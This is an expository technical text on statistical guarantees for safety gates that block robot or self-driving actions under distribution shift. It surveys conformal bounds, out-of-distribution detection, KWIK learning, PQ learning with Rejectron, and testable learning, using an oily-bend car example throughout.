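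A deployment gate can get a statistical guarantee by combining simulated and real trials. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) presents SureSim, which runs some starting conditions in both the simulator and reality and uses the average difference to correct the simulated success rate. Suppose a policy succeeds in 80 per cent of 1,000 simulated trials. In 50 further trials run both ways, it succeeds 82 per cent of the time in simulation and 66 per cent in reality. SureSim subtracts the 16-point difference from 80 to estimate a real success rate of 64 per cent, and calculates a confidence interval around that estimate.

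With physics-based simulators, this reduced the number of real trials needed for a similar interval by 20 to 25 per cent. A video model could replace the simulator, but the reduction would depend on how closely its outcomes match real outcomes from the same starting conditions.

The interval bounds the policy's average success rate, not the risk of the next plan, and it applies only to conditions like those in the real trials. An interval computed from real trials alone has the same limitation. *Physical AI* calculates that 20 successes in 20 trials support a success rate of at least 83.2 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level, and notes that such bounds don't show that a policy is robust to distribution shift.

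## What no method can guarantee under arbitrary shift

Every guarantee so far depends on an assumption about how conditions may change, such as exchangeable data or a known Lipschitz constant. A simple argument shows that neither more data nor a better method can remove the need for such an assumption.

### Two worlds with the same past

A car approaches a familiar bend at 50 km/h. In world A, the road is wet as usual. In world B, a film of oil that the car's sensors cannot detect covers the road halfway round the bend. The training data, the calibration errors, the camera images and the prediction errors of the last minute are identical in both worlds. Entering the bend at this speed is safe in A and causes a crash in B.

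A gate's decision depends only on these data, so it is the same in both worlds. The gate either lets the car crash in B or stops it unnecessarily in A. Randomizing the decision doesn't help, because the probabilities of these two errors always add up to 1. If the gate allows the action with probability p, the car crashes in B with probability p, and the gate blocks a safe action in A with probability 1 − p.

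If the data differ slightly between the worlds, the sum can be smaller, but not below 1 − t, where t is the total-variation distance between the two distributions of data. To keep each kind of mistake at 1 per cent, t must be at least 0.98, so it must almost always be possible to tell from the data which world the car is in. Recording more ordinary wet roads or training a larger network doesn't achieve that.

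Each way out adds an assumption:

| Way out | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Smoothness bound | The outcome can't differ much from that of a similar recorded case, so B is impossible |
| Conformal bound | Cases like B are no more common now than in the calibration data |
| Robust conformal bound | The shift is no larger than a stated size |
| Ensemble disagreement | The members disagree wherever a world like B is possible |
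| Another sensor | Its readings differ between A and B |
| Trying a milder action | The milder action is safe in both worlds and its outcome differs between them |
| Blocking the action | The fallback is safe in both worlds |
| Long-run coverage | A crash in B is acceptable as one miss among many steps |

### Average coverage and the current state

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) explains why no method can guarantee coverage for the car's current state, rather than only on average, without assumptions about the distribution. This is true even when there is no shift.

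The reason is a version of the two-worlds argument. Suppose a method guarantees 90 per cent coverage at almost every state, whatever the distribution. Suppose also that there are 1,000 calibration recordings, and that each has a one in a million chance of hitting a certain small patch of states. There is a 99.9 per cent chance that none of them hits the patch. In world A the errors in the patch are ordinary, while in world B they are spread evenly between 0 and some number M. The recordings almost always look the same in both worlds, so the method gives the same error bound in both. To cover 90 per cent of the errors in world B, this bound must average about 0.9M in the patch, even if the car is in world A. M can be any number, so the average bound is infinite. The only exceptions are states that recur exactly with positive probability, which continuous measurements such as speed don't produce.

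A weaker guarantee would be 95 per cent coverage in every group of situations that makes up at least 10 per cent of the driving. An ordinary bound computed at 99.5 per cent achieves this. It misses 0.5 per cent of the time overall, so even if all the misses fall within one tenth of the driving, it misses there only 5 per cent of the time. In general, to keep the miss rate to α in every group with a share of at least δ, this method needs an overall miss rate of αδ. Barber and colleagues prove that no distribution-free method can give essentially smaller bounds on average than this crude one. If fast bends make up 1 per cent of the driving and need 90 per cent coverage, the overall level has to be 99.9 per cent.

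The crude solution protects against a limited policy-induced shift. If a new planner visits no situation more than ten times as often as the careful driver did, and the errors in each situation stay the same, the bound's miss rate is at most ten times the old one. A 99.5 per cent bound then still holds at least 95 per cent of the time. But this guarantee requires knowing the factor of ten, and if the new planner takes a bend the careful driver never took, the factor is infinite.

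Engineers can get better bounds by naming the groups in advance, for example straights, gentle bends and sharp bends. Barber and colleagues compute a conformal bound for every sufficiently common group that contains the current state, then use the largest of these bounds. This works well if the collection of groups has a low VC dimension compared with the number of data points. The VC dimension measures the collection's complexity as the largest number of points from which the groups can pick out every possible subset. It is only 8 for the collection of all balls in the seven dimensions of the wet-road car's state and action. If the VC dimension is more than about twice the number of data points, the method can't improve on the crude solution.

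Later work weakens the guarantee in other ways. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) describes a method that approximates conditional coverage by assuming that the errors follow a mixture of distributions.

### When a detector can learn to recognise unfamiliar inputs

A gate could refuse every input that looks unfamiliar instead of bounding the error. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) examines when an algorithm can learn to do this from familiar examples alone. At test time, an unknown share of the inputs comes from another distribution, and the algorithm has to flag those and classify the rest correctly. Detection counts as learnable if, as examples accumulate, the algorithm's expected error approaches the best its class of functions can achieve, at a rate that holds for every permitted pair of familiar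 and unfamiliar distributions.

If every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions is permitted, detection is not learnable for any useful class of functions, because the two distributions can overlap. Suppose a gentle bend at 50 km/h can occur under both, with water on the road in the familiar one and oil in the unfamiliar one. The best decision is to accept this bend if nearly all test inputs are familiar and to flag it if nearly all are unfamiliar. The training examples contain no information about the proportion of unfamiliar test inputs, so no amount of them leads to the right decision in both cases.

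Excluding overlap doesn't solve the problem in general. For fully connected neural networks, Fang and colleagues prove that detection without overlap is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital measurements meet this condition, but that hardly helps because seven numbers, each recorded to one part in a thousand, allow 10²¹ combinations.

Detection can succeed if engineers restrict which distributions count as unfamiliar. If there are finitely many possible familiar distributions, detection is learnable exactly when, for each of them, a single function is nearly optimal on both the familiar data and every permitted unfamiliar distribution. This condition fits cases where the unfamiliar images clearly differ from the training images in content and style. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

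*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) reverses several of the negative results by using non-uniform learnability, in which the number of examples needed may vary from case to case. But engineers who don't know which case they are in can't tell when they have enough examples.

### Accurate answers or "don't know"

An unfamiliar input can still have a predictable outcome. If a quantity is known to change linearly with speed, measurements at 40 and 60 km/h determine its value at 90. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) builds a learning framework, KWIK, on this idea.

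The learner is given a class of functions that contains the true one. At each step, an adversary chooses an input, and the learner must either predict the output to within ε or answer "don't know". If it answers "don't know", it then observes the output, possibly with noise. A single inaccurate prediction makes the run a failure, and the probability of failure may be at most δ. The number of "don't know" answers must also stay below a fixed limit.

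In the simplest case, the output is a weighted sum w·x of the d numbers in the input x, there is no noise, and only the weights w are unknown. The learner works like this:

1. If the new input is a combination of earlier inputs, the output is the same combination of the earlier outputs, whatever the weights are. The learner predicts it exactly.
2. Otherwise, the learner answers "don't know", observes the output and stores the pair.

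Every stored input is linearly independent of the ones before it. A d-dimensional space can contain at most d such inputs, so the learner outputs "don't know" at most d times, whatever the order of the inputs.

For example, suppose the learner has seen the input [1,1,1] with output 3 and [1,0,0] with output 1. The input [0,1,1] is the difference between them, so its output must be 2. The input [0,0,1] isn't a linear combination of the two, so the learner answers "don't know". It then observes an output of 0, which determines the weights as [1,2,0] and lets it predict the output for any later input.

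Li and colleagues give the example of an agent choosing between routes with unknown costs. After the agent takes one route that costs 13, ordinary regression might fit the weights [1,1,1], which match the data perfectly. But those weights predict a cost of 14 for another route that costs 12, so the agent would keep taking the more expensive route forever. A KWIK learner would report that the other route's cost is unknown, so the agent would try that route and learn its cost.

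If the wet-road car's next state were an exact linear function of its seven state and action numbers, the model would need to decline to predict at most seven times. This guarantee allows for an adversary choosing the inputs, so it would also hold under policy-induced shift, even if a planner searched for the model's errors.

Other classes of functions are much more expensive:

- *Linear functions with noise.* The limit grows roughly as d³/ε⁴, so halving the permitted error allows 16 times as many refusals.
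- *An unknown probability.* Learning one transition probability to within 0.05, with 95 per cent confidence, takes up to 738 refusals. A system with many states needs this for every combination of state, action and next state.
- *Logical conjunctions.* For rules of the form "all of these conditions hold", chosen from n yes-or-no conditions, the learner may have to refuse about 2^(n/2) times. With 40 conditions, that is about a million. A learner that may make mistakes needs at most 41.
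- *Thresholds.* Suppose the tyres lose grip above some unknown speed. The adversary can always pick a speed between the highest one known to be safe and the lowest one known to be unsafe, so the learner may have to refuse forever. A planner that keeps pushing towards the limit would behave much like this adversary.

Unlike the KWIK learner, a gate also never observes the outcome of an action it blocks, so it will be just as uncertain the next time, and the limit of d refusals no longer applies. To learn the outcome, someone such as a human driver or a test team on a closed track has to carry out the action, or the machine has to try a milder version. In the linear case without noise, a milder version is just as informative, since [0, 0, 0.01] determines the third weight as well as [0, 0, 1] does. With noise, however, an input a hundred times smaller takes 10,000 times as many trials to estimate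 the weight equally well.

Allowing some mistakes makes more classes learnable. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026) considers sequences in which an adversary has replaced some of the inputs. It counts wrong answers on all inputs but wrongful refusals only on the unchanged ones. For any α between 0 and 1, some adversary can force a learner to make on the order of T^α wrong answers or T^(1−α) wrongful refusals over T steps. With 10,000 steps and α = 0.5, that means 100 of one or the other, up to a constant factor.

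### Using unlabelled inputs from the new situation

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) presents a method that does not need to observe an outcome after each refusal. The learner receives labelled examples from the old situation and unlabelled inputs from the new one. For the car, an input could be a state with a proposed action, and the label could be whether the car stays in its lane for the next second. The learner returns a classifier and a set of inputs on which to trust it. With high probability, only a small share of the new inputs may be both trusted and misclassified, and only a small share of the old inputs may fall outside the trusted set. This framework is called PQ learning, after the old distribution P and the new distribution Q.

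Their algorithm, Rejectron, works in rounds:

1. Fit a classifier h to the old examples.
2. Search the whole class for another function that also fits the old examples but disagrees with h on many of the new inputs that are still trusted.
3. Stop trusting h wherever the two disagree, and repeat until no function disagrees on more than a share ε of the new inputs.

The true function fits the old examples, so it is a candidate in every round. If h were still trusted and wrong on more than a fraction ε of the new inputs, the search would have continued. Rejectron resembles an ensemble, but it selects members that disagree with h. The networks in an ordinary ensemble may all make the same wrong prediction, whereas Rejectron searches for a function that contradicts it.

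With n old examples and n new inputs, both the error and the share of old inputs refused shrink roughly as √(d/n). Here d is now the VC dimension of the class of functions, which is the largest number of inputs the class can label in every possible way. For d = 10 and n = 100,000, the theorem guarantees at most about 20 per cent errors and 10 per cent refusals. Raising n to ten million lowers these bounds to 2.3 and 1.2 per cent. No algorithm can achieve a faster rate for every class.

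Under the theorem, the refusal rate in the new situation can exceed the rate on old inputs by as much as the total-variation distance between the two situations. If the situations have no inputs in common, Rejectron may refuse everything, and by the two-worlds argument this is unavoidable in some cases.

The labelling rule must also stay the same, so that an input has the same correct label in both situations. Goldwasser and colleagues state that they don't address changes in the rule. The oil on the road changes the dynamics, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

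### Accepting or rejecting a whole situation

The search in Rejectron is computationally intractable even for some simple classes. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) makes the problem easier by letting the learner reject the new situation as a whole. If the learner accepts, its error there must be at most ε with high probability. It must also accept, with high probability, whenever the new inputs have the same distribution as the old ones.

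One test compares the moments of the old and new inputs, which are averages of products of the input coordinates, such as speed squared or speed times steering angle. If all moments up to degree k are close, the learner fits a polynomial of degree k to the old examples and accepts. The squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so its average depends only on moments. If the moments match, two polynomials that are close on the old inputs are therefore close on the new ones. The proof also requires that polynomials approximate the true rule well from above and below.

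These tests are efficient for simple rules, such as a flat boundary between safe and unsafe inputs, but only if the old inputs follow a convenient distribution like the normal. For convex regions, any such learner needs time that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Early tests could also reject after a very small shift, a flaw that *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) corrects.

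If the rule linking inputs to outcomes changes, an accepted classifier can be badly wrong. Suppose oil alters the outcome for 30 per cent of the inputs but leaves the inputs themselves unchanged. The learner must still accept, because it sees the same distribution of inputs as before. Klivans and colleagues prove that some error proportional to λ is unavoidable, where λ is the smallest combined error that any single function in the class has on the old and new situations. Here λ could be as high as 0.3, and the learner can't detect this from unlabelled inputs.

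*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) gives the extension closest to dynamics models, with tests for predicting numbers instead of yes or no, using functions that neural networks can represent. The tests need old inputs without heavy tails and a limit on how extreme the old and new outputs can be. Under mild conditions, the computing time grows only polynomially for networks with bounded inputs and one hidden layer of a common type, but it grows exponentially for general smooth networks. For a smooth network with two hidden layers, ten neurons in the first and a tolerance of 0.1, the computing time is 2 raised to a power above 1,200, ignoring constants and logarithms. The guarantee limits only the average error over the new situation, not the error for a particular action.

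*Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the old distribution can be anything, rejecting whole situations is not fundamentally easier than rejecting single inputs, because any efficient learner that does the first can be converted into one that does the second. The original learner rejects when it detects a difference between old and new inputs, and the conversion amplifies this difference until it can identify regions that contain almost only new inputs. As a result, even flat boundaries become as hard to learn as certain logical formulas for which no efficient method is known.

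The same paper avoids this by letting the learner request labels for inputs of its choice before it sees the new situation. The learner can then learn flat boundaries efficiently and refuse individual inputs, without assumptions on either distribution. For a car, that would mean trying selected manoeuvres on a test track. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) also refuses individual inputs, but by combining polynomial regression with a filter that compares the old and new inputs.

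### How far the theorems reach for a moving machine

A dynamics model rarely meets the conditions of these theorems. A class of neural networks flexible enough to contain the true dynamics is very large. With a VC dimension of 100,000, which is modest for a network, Rejectron's theorem requires about 1.8 billion old examples and as many new inputs for the 20 per cent error limit. At 100 recordings per second, each set would take about 200 days to collect.

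The new inputs are also hard to collect because they depend on what the machine does. Engineers could record a planner's proposed actions while the careful driver stays in control, but this would only show what the planner proposes in the driver's states, not which states the planner would reach. Once the gate lets some of those actions through, the inputs change again. This is the same circular dependence that invalidates a fixed conformal margin.

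*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends PQ learning to whole trajectories and allows the dynamics to change arbitrarily. Its learner imitates an expert instead of predicting the next state, so the result doesn't contradict the two-worlds argument. The expert must choose actions by the same rule in both environments. The learner needs the expert's states and actions from the old environment, and the states the same expert visits in the new one.

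The SeqRejectron algorithm follows one policy that fits the demonstrations and compares it with a small set of others that also fit. It stops at the first state where any of the others would choose a different action. With enough data, it rarely stops in the old environment, and in the new one it performs nearly as well as the expert until it stops. The number of policies it compares doesn't depend on the length of the run.

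The experiments used an approximate version in which the expert took over after a stop. When the pendulum became 40 per cent heavier, this version closed 99.8 per cent of the performance gap between the imitator and the expert, and it stopped in 2.4 per cent of runs in the old environment. For a two-legged walker with its motor torque reduced to 40 per cent, it closed 51 per cent of the gap using policies trained to disagree with the imitator on the new states. Ordinary copies of the imitator, trained on resampled data, closed 16 per cent. This supports Rejectron's idea of searching for disagreement rather than leaving it to chance.

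A refusal also has to come in time. After a single shove at the start of a run, stopping did not help the walker, because its later states resembled familiar ones. In one version of the video game Space Invaders, handing over control late led to worse results than never handing over. After a large shift, the learner that Goel and colleagues describe may stop in nearly every run. They assume an expert can take over at any moment without penalty, which is not true for a car halfway round an oily bend.
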